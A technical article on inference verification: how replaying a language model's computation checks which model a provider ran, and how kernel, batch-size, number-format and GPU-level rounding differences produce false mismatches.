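# Numerical differences between GPUs and kernels, and the false mismatches they cause when checking which model was run

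## What a verifier checks, and why an honest run can fail

Inference verification means checking that a company that runs an AI model for others ran the model it promised. "Inference" is the use of a trained model, as opposed to its training. A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted language model gets back little besides text, which is weak evidence of which model produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that judging a model by its output is unreliable even when the answers are good.

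Providers also have reasons to economise. *TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2026) mentions smaller models and less precise numbers as common ways to save computation, neither of which the customer can see. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds skipping layers, shortening the context and reusing answers cached from someone else's similar question. If a provider does these things only occasionally, a reader cannot tell from the text.

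The provider runs a model and reports its output. The verifier, who may be a customer, an auditor or a quality team inside the provider's own company, checks the provider's claim about which model it ran. The direct way to check is to run the model again and compare the results. But two honest runs of the same model seldom produce exactly the same numbers, because chips and programs round and add in different ways. A verifier who insists on identical results will accuse honest providers, so the verifier has to decide how much difference to allow. A dishonest provider can then go undetected if its results stay within that limit.

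### Two incidents

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its language model Kimi K2, so any company can sell access to it. After complaints about uneven quality, Moonshot AI built a public test, described in its *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The test sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the responses with those of the official service. It concentrates on tool calls, the structured outputs that trigger outside software such as a search engine. One measure, an F1 score, combines the share of the provider's tool calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that the provider matched. In the results of 15 November 2025 for one version of K2, the provider Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%, while the other entries reached at least 80%. Several entries that passed on this measure still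 produced tool calls in the wrong format more than a quarter of the time.

Moonshot AI chose the 80% threshold after running its own official service several times and scoring it in the same way. The average was 84% and the lowest score was 82.7%, so the company accepted anything above 80%. Most of that variation probably comes from random sampling rather than chip arithmetic, since the runs shared no random seed. Finer checks also set their limits by measuring how much honest runs differ and allowing slightly more than that.

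A low score on such a test does not establish bad faith. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the anomalies to wrong sampling settings, and reports that subtler differences between third-party services and Kimi's own are "widespread". vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce the official tool-calling results on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. In the end, the engineer recommended copies of K2 with updated chat templates, the text patterns that wrap a conversation before the model processes it.

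The second incident involved a developer serving its own models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate bugs that degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to load balancing. A faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave high probability to absurd tokens, such as a Thai word in the answer to an English question. A compiler bug on the same kind of chip caused a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens to return wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

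A workaround for a number-format problem had been hiding the compiler bug. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token was sometimes dropped, because some operations ran in 16-bit precision and others in 32-bit, and the two gave different results for which token was most probable. Anthropic installed the workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because it believed a rewrite had fixed the cause. The removal exposed the fault in the approximate search. The company's benchmarks did not detect the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It took weeks of user complaints and an investigation to separate the three causes. Tests of overall quality are too coarse to identify such faults reliably, which is a reason to compare the computation itself.

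### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass runs the tokens through the model's layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by matrices of weights and applies some other functions. The intermediate results are called activations. The forward pass ends by producing one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next.

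Greedy sampling takes the token with the highest logit. Random sampling converts the logits into probabilities and draws a token from them. The temperature setting controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens, and a seed fixes the random numbers used. The same logits, temperature and seed always give the same token, so randomness alone doesn't prevent a verifier who knows the seed from checking the output.

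Generation has two phases. During prefill, the provider's software processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. It stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step.

Quantization and mixture-of-experts routing also matter for verification. Quantization means storing weights, activations or the KV cache in fewer bits, which saves memory and time but loses some accuracy. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In some systems, the choice of experts also depends on which other customers' requests are being processed at the same time.

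### The replay check

A verifier who holds the weights can check a claimed run as follows.

1. Provider and verifier agree on a specification: the model and its weights, the number format, the sampling settings and the random seed.
2. The provider generates an answer and hands over its tokens. Some schemes also require a fingerprint, a short summary of the activations.
3. The verifier joins the prompt and the answer into one sequence and runs a single forward pass over it. This pass, the replay, gives the verifier's own activations and logits at every position.
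4. At each position of the answer, the verifier compares the replay with what the provider sent.

To compare tokens, the verifier applies the agreed sampling rule and seed to the replayed logits and checks whether it gets the same token. If the provider reports logits or an activation fingerprint, the verifier can directly measure how far those values are from its own. In both cases, the replay follows the provider's tokens. If the verifier generated a fresh answer instead, the two texts would diverge after one early disagreement, and everything after it would be useless for comparison.

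Replay also takes less GPU time than generation. The answer already exists, so the verifier can process all of it in prefill mode, as if it were part of the prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts prefill throughput at three to five times that of decode. A decode step reads the model's weights from memory to add one token to each answer, whereas a prefill pass uses each reading for many positions at once. Providers recover part of this loss by decoding many customers' answers together, so the advantage is a small multiple rather than a factor of hundreds. The verifier can reduce the work further by replaying only a random sample of answers, since a systematic fault such as the wrong weights will show up in nearly all of them.

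The verifier computes in one large pass what the provider computed in many small steps, and the two jobs often use different GPU programs. Their numerical results are therefore likely to differ somewhat, even when both parties use the same type of chip and run the same model.

Song notes that a verifier needs the weights, the full context in plain text and the sampling seed to replay a run. The customer of a closed model has none of these, so the check suits models with public weights, auditors with privileged access, and companies that want to test their own servers.

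### Number formats and the order of addition

Activations and weights are floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent and a fraction. A format's exponent bits set its range, and its fraction bits set its precision. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the layouts of the formats that matter most here.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between neighbours just above 1 |
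|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |

The gap in the last column is the ULP (unit in the last place), the distance between neighbouring representable numbers at a given size. It grows with the size of the number, and for values from 2ᵉ up to 2ᵉ⁺¹ in a format with f fraction bits, it is 2ᵉ⁻ᶠ. Nearly every operation rounds its result to the nearest representable number, which causes an error of at most half a ULP.

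Floating-point addition rounds each sum, so it is not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the result. Badash and colleagues illustrate this in FP16 with the numbers 65504, −65504 and 1. (65504 − 65504) + 1 gives 1, but 65504 + (−65504 + 1) gives 0. FP16 numbers of this size are 32 apart, so the exact value of −65504 + 1, which is −65503, rounds back to −65504.

Real chips show the same effect. Badash and colleagues multiplied the vector (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) on two NVIDIA GPUs. The true answer is about 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0, although neither GPU was faulty. These inputs are deliberately extreme, and ordinary activations lead to much smaller discrepancies. But a model performs hundreds of large matrix multiplications per token, and each number they output is a sum of thousands of products. The order in which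 those products are added varies with the chip and the kernel, the GPU program that carries out the operation.

Such differences between runs that all follow the specification are benign noise. They are a problem for a verifier because they resemble the traces of tampering. A provider who secretly serves a BF16 model in FP8 also introduces rounding errors. These errors are larger, since four fewer fraction bits make the gaps between representable values sixteen times as wide, but they are of the same kind and are scattered over the same activations. The verifier has to distinguish tampering from benign noise mainly by the size and pattern of the errors.

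### Why cryptographic proofs do not settle the matter

A zero-knowledge proof would let a provider show that a committed model produced a given answer without revealing the weights, and nobody would have to repeat the run. Proofs still take much more computation than inference. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU compared with ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load. The proof in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) is not zero-knowledge; it takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Both systems prove an integer version of the model, because floating-point results change with the order of addition. Solberg's integer version agrees with the BF16 original on the most probable token at only 86.3% of positions.

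If a provider served the integer version to customers, the proof would cover exactly what ran. For providers that keep their floating-point engines, Song proposes proving randomly chosen pieces of the native computation instead. Each piece passes if its result lies within an error radius around a reference value, so the proof again includes a tolerance.

### The check as a hypothesis test

Karvonen and colleagues treat the replay check as a statistical test of two hypotheses. Under H₀, the provider followed the specification and every discrepancy is benign noise. Under H₁, the provider deviated from it, for example by using other weights, stronger quantization or a different temperature. The verifier gives each token a score that rises with the disagreement between provider and replay. One such score, Token-DiFR, measures how far the provider's token falls short of the token the verifier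 would have drawn with the same seed. The verifier then combines the scores of many tokens into one number S, often by averaging, and flags the batch if S exceeds the tolerance τ.

To choose τ, Karvonen and colleagues run the specification on trusted hardware and record the scores. This calibration set can come from one machine or from several honest configurations, which are combinations of hardware and software that the verifier accepts as following the specification. Pooling scores from several configurations protects an honest provider who uses a different GPU from a false mismatch. It also widens the range of scores that count as honest, which makes small violations harder to detect.

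A verifier has to average scores over a batch of tokens because one token carries too little information. Suppose honest token scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ, and a violation raises the mean to μ₁ without changing σ. If the scores are independent, the average over n tokens has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the two means are (μ₁ − μ₀)√n/σ of these standard deviations apart. The verifier can't detect a 0.1σ increase in the mean from a single token. With about 2,200 tokens and a tolerance midway between the two means, it would misjudge roughly 1% of honest batches and 1% of violating ones. Averaging works this well only when the violation affects every token. If a provider alters five tokens in a long answer, each additional honest token moves the average closer to the honest mean.

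A verifier can flag an honest run as a violation (a false rejection) or accept a violation as honest (missed tampering). The false positive rate is the share of honest batches that the verifier flags. Raising τ lowers this rate but lets more tampering through. To compare scoring methods without choosing a single τ, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of violations caught against the false positive rate as τ varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen violating batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because the full AUC also counts performance at tolerances that would flag half of all honest providers, Karvonen and colleagues plot it at a false positive rate of 1%.

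Researchers disagree about whether a tolerance is a sound basis for verification. Yao and colleagues argue that it is the right notion of correctness, because users rarely depend on the last bits of a number and any output within justified error limits is as good as another. Badash and colleagues object that there is no formal guarantee behind the usual assumption that hardware differences are small enough to ignore, and that a malicious provider might exploit the tolerance to make imperceptible but harmful changes. The disagreement is largely about how much an attacker can achieve within the limits, which cannot be determined by calibrating on honest runs.

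Even a 1% false positive rate can make most accusations wrong when violations are rare. If 10 of 10,000 batches are violations, a verifier who catches all 10 will also flag about 100 honest batches, so only about one accusation in eleven is correct. A second check on fresh answers from the same provider would clear nearly all of the 100 if their high scores were due to chance. It would not help a provider whose GPU or kernel was missing from the calibration set, because the same numerical differences would recur in every batch.

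## Why kernels and chips compute different numbers

Two runs of the same model can disagree for two reasons. In true nondeterminism, the same program on the same machine returns different bits each time it processes the same input. In non-invariance, every setup repeats its own result exactly, but a change of setup, such as a different GPU or batch size, changes the result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) separates the two because a verifier can handle random discrepancies only by allowing a tolerance, but can in principle reproduce a non-invariant result bit for bit with enough knowledge of the provider's setup.

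Parallelism alone does not make a GPU's results vary, although it is the usual explanation. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and they might finish in an unpredictable order and add their contributions in that order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, tests this idea on a single operation. A short script multiplies the same two random 2,048 × 2,048 BF16 matrices 1,000 times and compares each result with a reference. All of them match in every bit.

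### How a kernel computes one output element

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. The inputs are an M × K matrix of activations, with one row per token, and a K × N matrix of weights. Each output element is a sum of K products:

d = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ, with k = K

*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists the layer shapes of 16 open-weight models. In the attention and dense feed-forward layers, K ranges from 2,048 to 33,792.

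A typical kernel divides the output matrix into tiles of, for example, 128 × 128 elements and assigns each tile to one of the GPU's cores. The core keeps a running total, the accumulator, for every element of its tile, usually in FP32. It then steps through the K dimension. Each tensor-core instruction multiplies a small block of one matrix by a small block of the other and adds a group of products to each accumulator. If an instruction adds 16 products and K is 4,096, every output element receives 256 such additions in a fixed order. At the end, the kernel rounds each accumulator to the output format, such as BF16, and writes it to memory.

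Tile size by itself does not change the result. Yang and colleagues explain that the height and width of a tile only determine which thread holds which element, and each element keeps its own accumulator. They compiled 6,304 versions of an FP16 matrix multiplication with different settings, and all of them returned the same bits. The result does depend on how many products one instruction adds. If K is not a multiple of the kernel's step, it also depends on whether the short step comes first or last, because that changes which products are rounded together.

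Split-K kernels change the sum more drastically. A 1,024 × 1,024 output matrix split into 128 × 128 tiles gives only 64 pieces of work, so more than half of an H100's 132 active cores would be idle. A split-K kernel divides the K products into parts and gives each part to a different core. Each core sums its part from zero, and a final step adds the partial sums. Two parts are enough to occupy 128 cores, but each result now comes from two short chains of additions and a merge instead of one long chain. Some split-K kernels keep the partial sums in FP32, while others round them to the output format before the merge, which loses far more precision.

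Yang and colleagues found a way to locate where cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source library for matrix multiplication, splits a sum into parts. They fill a row with zeros except for a tiny number r at the start and two large adjacent values, +L and −L, further along. The true sum is r. If all three values fall in the same part, rounding erases r when the kernel adds L to it, and −L then cancels L, so the output is 0. If the pair falls in a later part, L and −L cancel before that part is added to r, so the output is r. For an FP16 multiplication with K = 576 on a GB300 GPU, the output switched from 0 to r when the pair reached position 192. It returned to 0 only at position 383, where the pair straddled the next boundary between parts. The library was therefore dividing the sum into three parts of 192 products.

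When there is only one row of activations, tiles help little, so libraries use matrix-vector kernels instead. In these kernels, a group of threads computes each output element. Each thread adds up pieces of the sum taken at regular intervals along K, and the threads then combine their totals in pairs until one number remains. This adds the same K products in a third arrangement.

### What changes the reduction order

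The library selects one of these designs according to the shape of the matrices, which depends on the batch size. During decode, each request contributes one new token, so M is the number of requests in the batch. During prefill, M is the number of requests times their length. A provider that serves one user at night and sixty at noon may therefore use different kernels for the same request.

Thinking Machines show the effect with two large matrices whose entries range from −1000 to 1000. They compute the first row of the product in two ways, by multiplying only the first row of one matrix by the other matrix, and by multiplying all 2,048 rows and then reading off the first. Each method gives the same result every time, but the two results differ by as much as 1,669.25. The gap looks so big because the individual products are as large as a million and mostly cancel.

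For this reason, a replay often uses different kernels from the original run. If the provider decoded a 2,000-token answer alongside 60 other requests, M was about 60 at every step, but M is 2,000 in the verifier's single prefill pass.

Two other operations in a language model add up long lists of numbers. RMSNorm, which rescales each token's activations, needs the sum of their squares. With many tokens in the batch, a kernel can give each token to one core. With few tokens, it may split a single token's sum across several cores to avoid leaving cores idle, which changes the order of addition. Attention combines information from all earlier tokens, so its sums get longer as the text grows. The widely used FlashAttention kernels process the earlier tokens in blocks and keep a running maximum, denominator and output. Whenever a new block raises the maximum, the kernel rescales what it has accumulated.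 The block width would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but every block boundary adds a rounding, as Yang and colleagues note.

The software version also affects the result. cuBLAS selects kernels with an unpublished internal cost model, so Yang and colleagues had to reconstruct a separate table of choices for each GPU generation and each major version of the library. On a GB300, version 13.1.1 can split a sum of K = 8,648 products into nine parts, while version 12.8.5 does not split it. The newer version also has a bug in this case. Its nine parts cover only 960 products each, so it never adds the last eight, and multiplying matrices of ones returns 8,640 instead of 8,648. Ordinary PyTorch calls do not reach this code, but an honest provider who calls the library directly could, and its results would then differ from a verifier's by more than rounding. A driver update can also change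 the bits, because the driver sometimes compiles a kernel when a program loads it.

Autotuning adds a source of variation that no version number records. An autotuner compiles a kernel in many configurations, times them on the machine and keeps the fastest, so two identical servers can end up with configurations that give different bits. Yang and colleagues compiled kernels in many configurations on a GB300 and counted the distinct results.

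| Kernel | Configurations | Distinct results |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (FP16) | 6,304 | 1 |
| Split-K matrix multiplication | 4 | 4 |
| Softmax | 144 | 4 |
| RMSNorm | 144 | 8 |
| LayerNorm | 144 | 9 |
| 16 other reductions | 2,304 | 81 |
| FlashAttention | 2,720 | 266 |

Changing the configuration has little effect on the result of an ordinary matrix multiplication, because each output element is summed in a single accumulator. In the other kernels, the configuration determines which threads contribute to each sum.

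Large models need several GPUs, and how the work is divided among them can also change the order of addition. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of a weight matrix. If the GPUs split the K dimension, each computes a partial sum, and a network operation adds the partial sums. This is split-K across GPUs, and the number of GPUs determines where the sum is divided, so a provider with four GPUs and a verifier with two will add the same products in different groups. Pipeline parallelism doesn't change the order, because it assigns whole layers to different GPUs and never divides a sum.

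### Atomic additions

Some kernels are truly nondeterministic, nearly always because they use atomic additions. An atomic addition is a hardware operation that lets many threads add to the same memory location without losing any contribution, but it does not fix the order of the additions. Cankaya lists several conditions that affect the order, including the state of the GPU's caches, its clock frequency and slowdowns due to heat. None of these repeats exactly from run to run. If 100 cores each add one number to a shared total, two runs can add the numbers in different orders and round differently.

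Thinking Machines give two reasons why inference seldom needs atomic additions. First, a batch usually contains enough separate sums to occupy the GPU, so a kernel can compute each sum on a single core. Second, if a kernel must split a sum across cores, it can store the partial results separately and then add them in a fixed order, which slows most operations very little. As a result, the forward pass of a language model usually contains no atomic additions. They are more common in training, for example in the backward pass of FlashAttention, where avoiding them significantly reduces performance.

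### Server load as the main cause

A hosted model can give varying answers at temperature 0, where sampling is greedy, even if its kernels are deterministic. Thinking Machines trace the variation to server load. As the number of other users changes, so does the batch size, which changes the reduction order and therefore the numbers. The server would return exactly the same answers given exactly the same set of requests, but a single user cannot see or control the other requests, so the result looks random. The same would happen on a server with CPUs or Google's TPUs.

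Slides from UNC Charlotte summarise an experiment in which Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers agreed on the first 102 tokens. Thinking Machines then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which keep the same reduction order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This is strong evidence that the variation came from reduction order changing with batch size, at least for one server whose hardware and software stay the same. Batch-invariant kernels do not necessarily remove the further differences that arise when a verifier uses another GPU or library version.

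### How a tensor core adds

So far the chip has only carried out additions in an order that the software chose. But chips also differ in how they perform a single tensor-core instruction, and software has no influence over that. NVIDIA's documentation leaves the order of accumulation and the rounding unspecified, as Valpey et al. (2025) note. Researchers have had to work out the rules from the outside, by feeding the chips carefully chosen inputs. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, describe the procedure that NVIDIA's tensor cores follow for most formats:

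1. Multiply each pair of inputs exactly and write the product as a significand times a power of two.
2. Find the largest exponent among the products and the incoming accumulator.
3. Shift every number to that exponent, keep a fixed number of fraction bits, and discard everything to the right of them.
4. Add the shifted numbers exactly, as if they were integers.
5. Convert the sum to FP32 and cut off any bits that do not fit.

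The order of the products within one such step has no effect, because the addition in step 4 is exact. The losses occur in step 3, where a small product next to a large one loses its lowest bits or disappears altogether. Ordinary floating-point addition would normalise and round after each operation, which requires extra circuitry. PyTorch's *Some matrix multiplication engines are not as accurate as we thought* explains that the silicon area and power of such a unit depend strongly on the precision of its accumulation, so designers have a reason to keep the window narrow.

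The window width and the number of products per step vary between GPU generations. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) measured both in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, and their window widths agree with those of Xie and colleagues.

| GPU | Fraction bits kept (FP16 and BF16 inputs) | Products added at once (FP16 and BF16 inputs) | Fraction bits kept (native FP8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 23 | 4 | – |
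| A100 | 24 | 8 | – |
| L40S | 24 | 8 | 13 |
| H100 | 25 | 16 | 13 |
| B200 | 25 | 16 | 25 |

*Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites widths of 24, 25 and 26 bits for the V100, A100 and H100, which are the same windows counted with one more bit for the digit before the binary point.

A sum of five products, one equal to 1 and four equal to 2⁻²⁵, shows the effect of one bit when the accumulator starts at zero. The true sum is 1 + 4 × 2⁻²⁵ = 1 + 2⁻²³, the first FP32 number above 1. Either chip can add all five products in one step, and the largest exponent is that of the 1.

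- The A100 keeps fraction bits down to 2⁻²⁴. Each of the four small products lies just below that, so the chip discards all four and returns 1.
- The H100 keeps fraction bits down to 2⁻²⁵. Each small product survives as a single bit, the four add up to 2⁻²³, and the chip returns 1 + 2⁻²³.

Valpey et al. point out that truncating during alignment differs from rounding the sum toward zero. In the example, the true sum can be represented exactly in FP32, so rounding it toward zero would change nothing, yet the A100 loses the whole contribution of the four small terms.

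The number of products added per step also affects the result. Suppose the four small products come first, in one group of eight, and the 1 is in the next group. An A100 adds the first group separately. The largest exponent in that group is that of 2⁻²⁵, so the chip adds the small products without loss and gets 2⁻²³. When it adds the 1 in the next step, 2⁻²³ is large enough to stay inside the window, and the sum is correct. The A100 therefore gives two answers for the same five products, depending on their positions. An H100 adds all 16 products in one step and returns the correct sum either way.

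Even the factors of a product can affect the result. On a V100, Khattak and Mikaitis added 2.25 and two terms of 2⁻²³. The chip returned 2.25 + 2⁻²² when they formed 2.25 as 1.5 × 1.5, but 2.25 when they formed it as 1 × 2.25. The chip does not normalise products before aligning them, so 1.5 × 1.5 keeps a smaller exponent than 1 × 2.25, which leaves room for one more low-order bit.

In FP8, the differences are much larger. When the H100's native FP8 instruction adds one product equal to 1 and eight equal to 2⁻¹⁴, its window of 13 fraction bits discards the eight small products, and it returns 1. A B200 keeps them and returns about 1.0005. DeepSeek found the H100's window too narrow for stable training, and Xie and colleagues recommend using FP16 instructions for FP8 data on this generation of GPUs, although this is slower. The H100 can also multiply FP8 matrices with an older type of instruction.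 Khattak and Mikaitis found that this instruction first converts the numbers to FP16 and then uses the FP16 circuits, which have 25 fraction bits. Two honest providers with the same GPU and the same FP8 weights can therefore get noticeably different sums if their kernels use different instructions.

AMD's MI250X adds FP16 products pairwise in groups of four, with ordinary FP32 additions. Its successor, the MI300X, aligns and truncates much as NVIDIA's chips do, but rounds down (toward minus infinity) at a later stage. Xie and colleagues computed 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001 with one of its FP16 instructions and got −0.25. Instructions that round to nearest or toward zero return 0. The example is extreme, but in simulations with random inputs the MI300X's errors also tended to be negative. Such errors may not cancel when a verifier averages over many activations.

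Rules that researchers inferred from tests may be incomplete, because the tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A single FP8 sum with 16 pairs of factors has about 10⁷⁷. Xie and colleagues compared their software models with the real chips on more than a million random inputs per instruction and found no mismatch apart from the encoding of some invalid results. Khattak and Mikaitis used up to ten million inputs, but discovered one rule, about extremely small BF16 and TF32 products, only after a user reported a mismatch. The models are probably exact for ordinary activations, but an unusual input could still reveal an undiscovered rule.

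### Approximate functions and the choice of precision

A language model also needs exponentials, reciprocals and square roots. Attention uses exponentials to turn scores into weights, and RMSNorm divides by a square root. The IEEE 754 standard requires correctly rounded results for basic arithmetic and square roots, but not for exponentials. NVIDIA's GPUs compute these functions in special function units, which use lookup tables built into the chip. Cankaya found that the same input always gives the same output, but that outputs deviate from the correctly rounded value by up to 2 ULP and the tables vary by GPU architecture.

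The software can cause similar deviations. Many models encode a token's position with sines and cosines, and NVIDIA's math library returns slightly different values for these than the standard library on a CPU. NVIDIA's compiler may also make changes that don't appear in the model's source code, such as replacing a division with a multiplication by the reciprocal, or fusing a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice.

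The number format has a larger effect than any of these. TF32 is easy to overlook because it occupies 32 bits in memory, like FP32. But tensor cores treat the 13 lowest bits of each TF32 input as zero, as Xie and colleagues confirmed, which leaves 10 fraction bits, as in FP16. If a provider runs an "FP32" model through TF32 instructions, the inputs are therefore 8,192 times as coarse.

The format also determines how small differences between kernels grow. A discrepancy of 2⁻²³ in an FP32 accumulator usually disappears when the kernel rounds the result to BF16, because neighbouring BF16 numbers just above 1 are 2⁻⁷ apart. But if the accumulator is very close to the midpoint between two BF16 numbers, the discrepancy can change which one the kernel rounds to. The stored activation then changes by one BF16 ULP, 65,536 times the original difference. As a result, most activations are identical,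 but a few differ by enough to affect later layers.

Cankaya compared the outputs of cuBLAS and CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source kernel library, on the same inputs in the model Qwen3-4B. On an H100 with 256 tokens, 0.47% of the BF16 outputs of one feed-forward multiplication differed, which is about what would result if small differences in the FP32 accumulator occasionally changed how an output rounds. On an L40 with 256 tokens, 37% of the outputs of another multiplication differed, typically by 1 or 2 ULP. Accumulator differences are too small to explain such a high share. A more likely cause is a split-K kernel that rounds its partial sums to BF16 before merging them, although Cankaya does not identify the reason. With 8,000 tokens, the two libraries agreed on every output of that multiplication.

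### Cankaya's reproducibility experiments

Cankaya also tested whole models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families on rented NVIDIA GPUs, using vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library. None of the runs used the settings that force deterministic behaviour. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. To compare two decode runs, Cankaya fed both the same tokens, as in a replay. Cankaya measured the difference between two runs as the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences) between their log-probabilities or internal activations.

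The repeatability test compared pairs of runs with the same GPU product, software versions, attention kernel, quantization format, quantization kernel, number of tensor-parallel GPUs and batch size. The distance between runs was exactly zero for nearly every pair. Two A100 cards from different cloud companies also gave identical results, even though one used a different connection to the rest of the server. Small manufacturing differences between cards evidently do not affect the arithmetic.

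The exceptions all involved integer quantization. Kernels for such models convert the stored 4-bit or 8-bit integers back to floating-point numbers as they multiply, a step called dequantization. Only some of the models with integer weights gave different log-probabilities on repeated runs. Cankaya isolated the cause with Qwen3-8B. Its log-probabilities were identical across runs with weights in the AWQ format, but with GPTQ weights they were identical only when vLLM used the Marlin kernel. When Cankaya switched Marlin off, vLLM fell back on the exllama kernel, which contains atomic additions, and the results varied. The 4-bit model Kimi-K2-Thinking also varied, and Cankaya attributes this to its dequantization as well. A specification that names only "4-bit weights" is therefore not enough to tell whether the provider can reproduce its own results.

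Several changes of setup left the outputs identical:

- Pipeline parallelism made no difference when Cankaya spread Mistral Small 3 over one, two and four A100s.
- Minor firmware differences and an update from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 had no effect. (CUDA is NVIDIA's software platform for GPU programs.) The release notes for the update mention no new kernels for the A100.
- The content of the other requests in a batch never mattered, only their number. A mixture-of-experts model could in principle behave differently, because the other users' tokens affect how many rows each expert has to process.
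- In prefill, the batch size stopped mattering once the sequences were longer than about 4,000 tokens. With so many rows, the library seems to settle on one kernel.

In decode, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave the same result, probably because the library pads both to the same shape or uses the same kernel. This happened less often as the text grew longer. A verifier who replays long prompts can therefore ignore the batch size during prefill, but not during decode.

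A larger software update, from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1, changed the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B (the activations that pass from layer to layer) by 1% to 5% of their magnitude, and the difference accumulated with depth. Cankaya attributes this to changes in the cuBLAS kernel catalogue, which led the library to select different kernels for the A100. A difference of a few percent is far larger than a single BF16 rounding error, and it arose with the same weights, number format and GPU type. A verifier who calibrated a tight tolerance on one CUDA version could reject every honest provider on the other.

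The experiments across GPU types ran Qwen2.5-7B in FP16 on a 1,134-token prompt, ten times on each GPU. The H100 and H200 results matched exactly, as expected from chips with the same tensor cores. The distance was 0.526 between the A100 and H100, and 0.450 between the A100 and L40S. Cankaya interprets the non-zero distances as signs of differences between chip architectures. But Khattak and Mikaitis found that the A100 and L40S have identical tensor-core arithmetic for FP16, so tensor-core arithmetic cannot explain the 0.450. The special function units may contribute, but the library probably also selects different kernels for the two chips, so much of the apparent hardware difference may come from software.

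From these comparisons, Cankaya roughly ranks the causes by the size of their effect. Quantization format and numerical precision have the largest effect, followed by the attention implementation and then the GPU product. Batch size, the number of tensor-parallel GPUs and the difference between prefill and decode have the smallest. The effects of separate causes approximately add up, so a verifier who matches one more part of the provider's setup can usually expect a smaller discrepancy.

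The ranking affects what a verifier can detect with a different type of GPU. Cankaya measured the distance between a claimed run and a replay with one wrong setting, then divided it by the distance between A100 and H100 runs with all settings matched. The wrong setting can be distinguished from the hardware difference when this ratio is well above 1, but not when it is near 1.

| Setting that differed | Ratio in prefill | Ratio in decode |
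|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights in AWQ or GPTQ format | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention implementation | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Marlin kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Number of tensor-parallel GPUs | 0.90 | not measured |

AWQ and GPTQ round the weights differently, so the two versions are in effect different models and are unsurprisingly easy to tell apart. The attention implementations compute the same function but are also easy to tell apart, so the specification or the calibration set has to cover them too. Batch size is hard to recover, even on the same type of GPU, if the verifier replays a decoded answer in prefill mode. On A100s alone, that ratio was 0.98.

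## How rounding differences change the generated text

Most numerical differences between kernels and chips don't change the generated text. A few change a token, and after that two runs of the same model on the same prompt can produce completely different answers.

### From one layer to the logits

Nearly all language models keep a running list of activations for every token, known as the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back. If a kernel rounds one number differently in the first layer, the next matrix multiplication uses that number in thousands of sums, changing each one slightly. Rounding the sums to the output format removes most of these changes, but later layers use the ones that remain. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary to get the logits.

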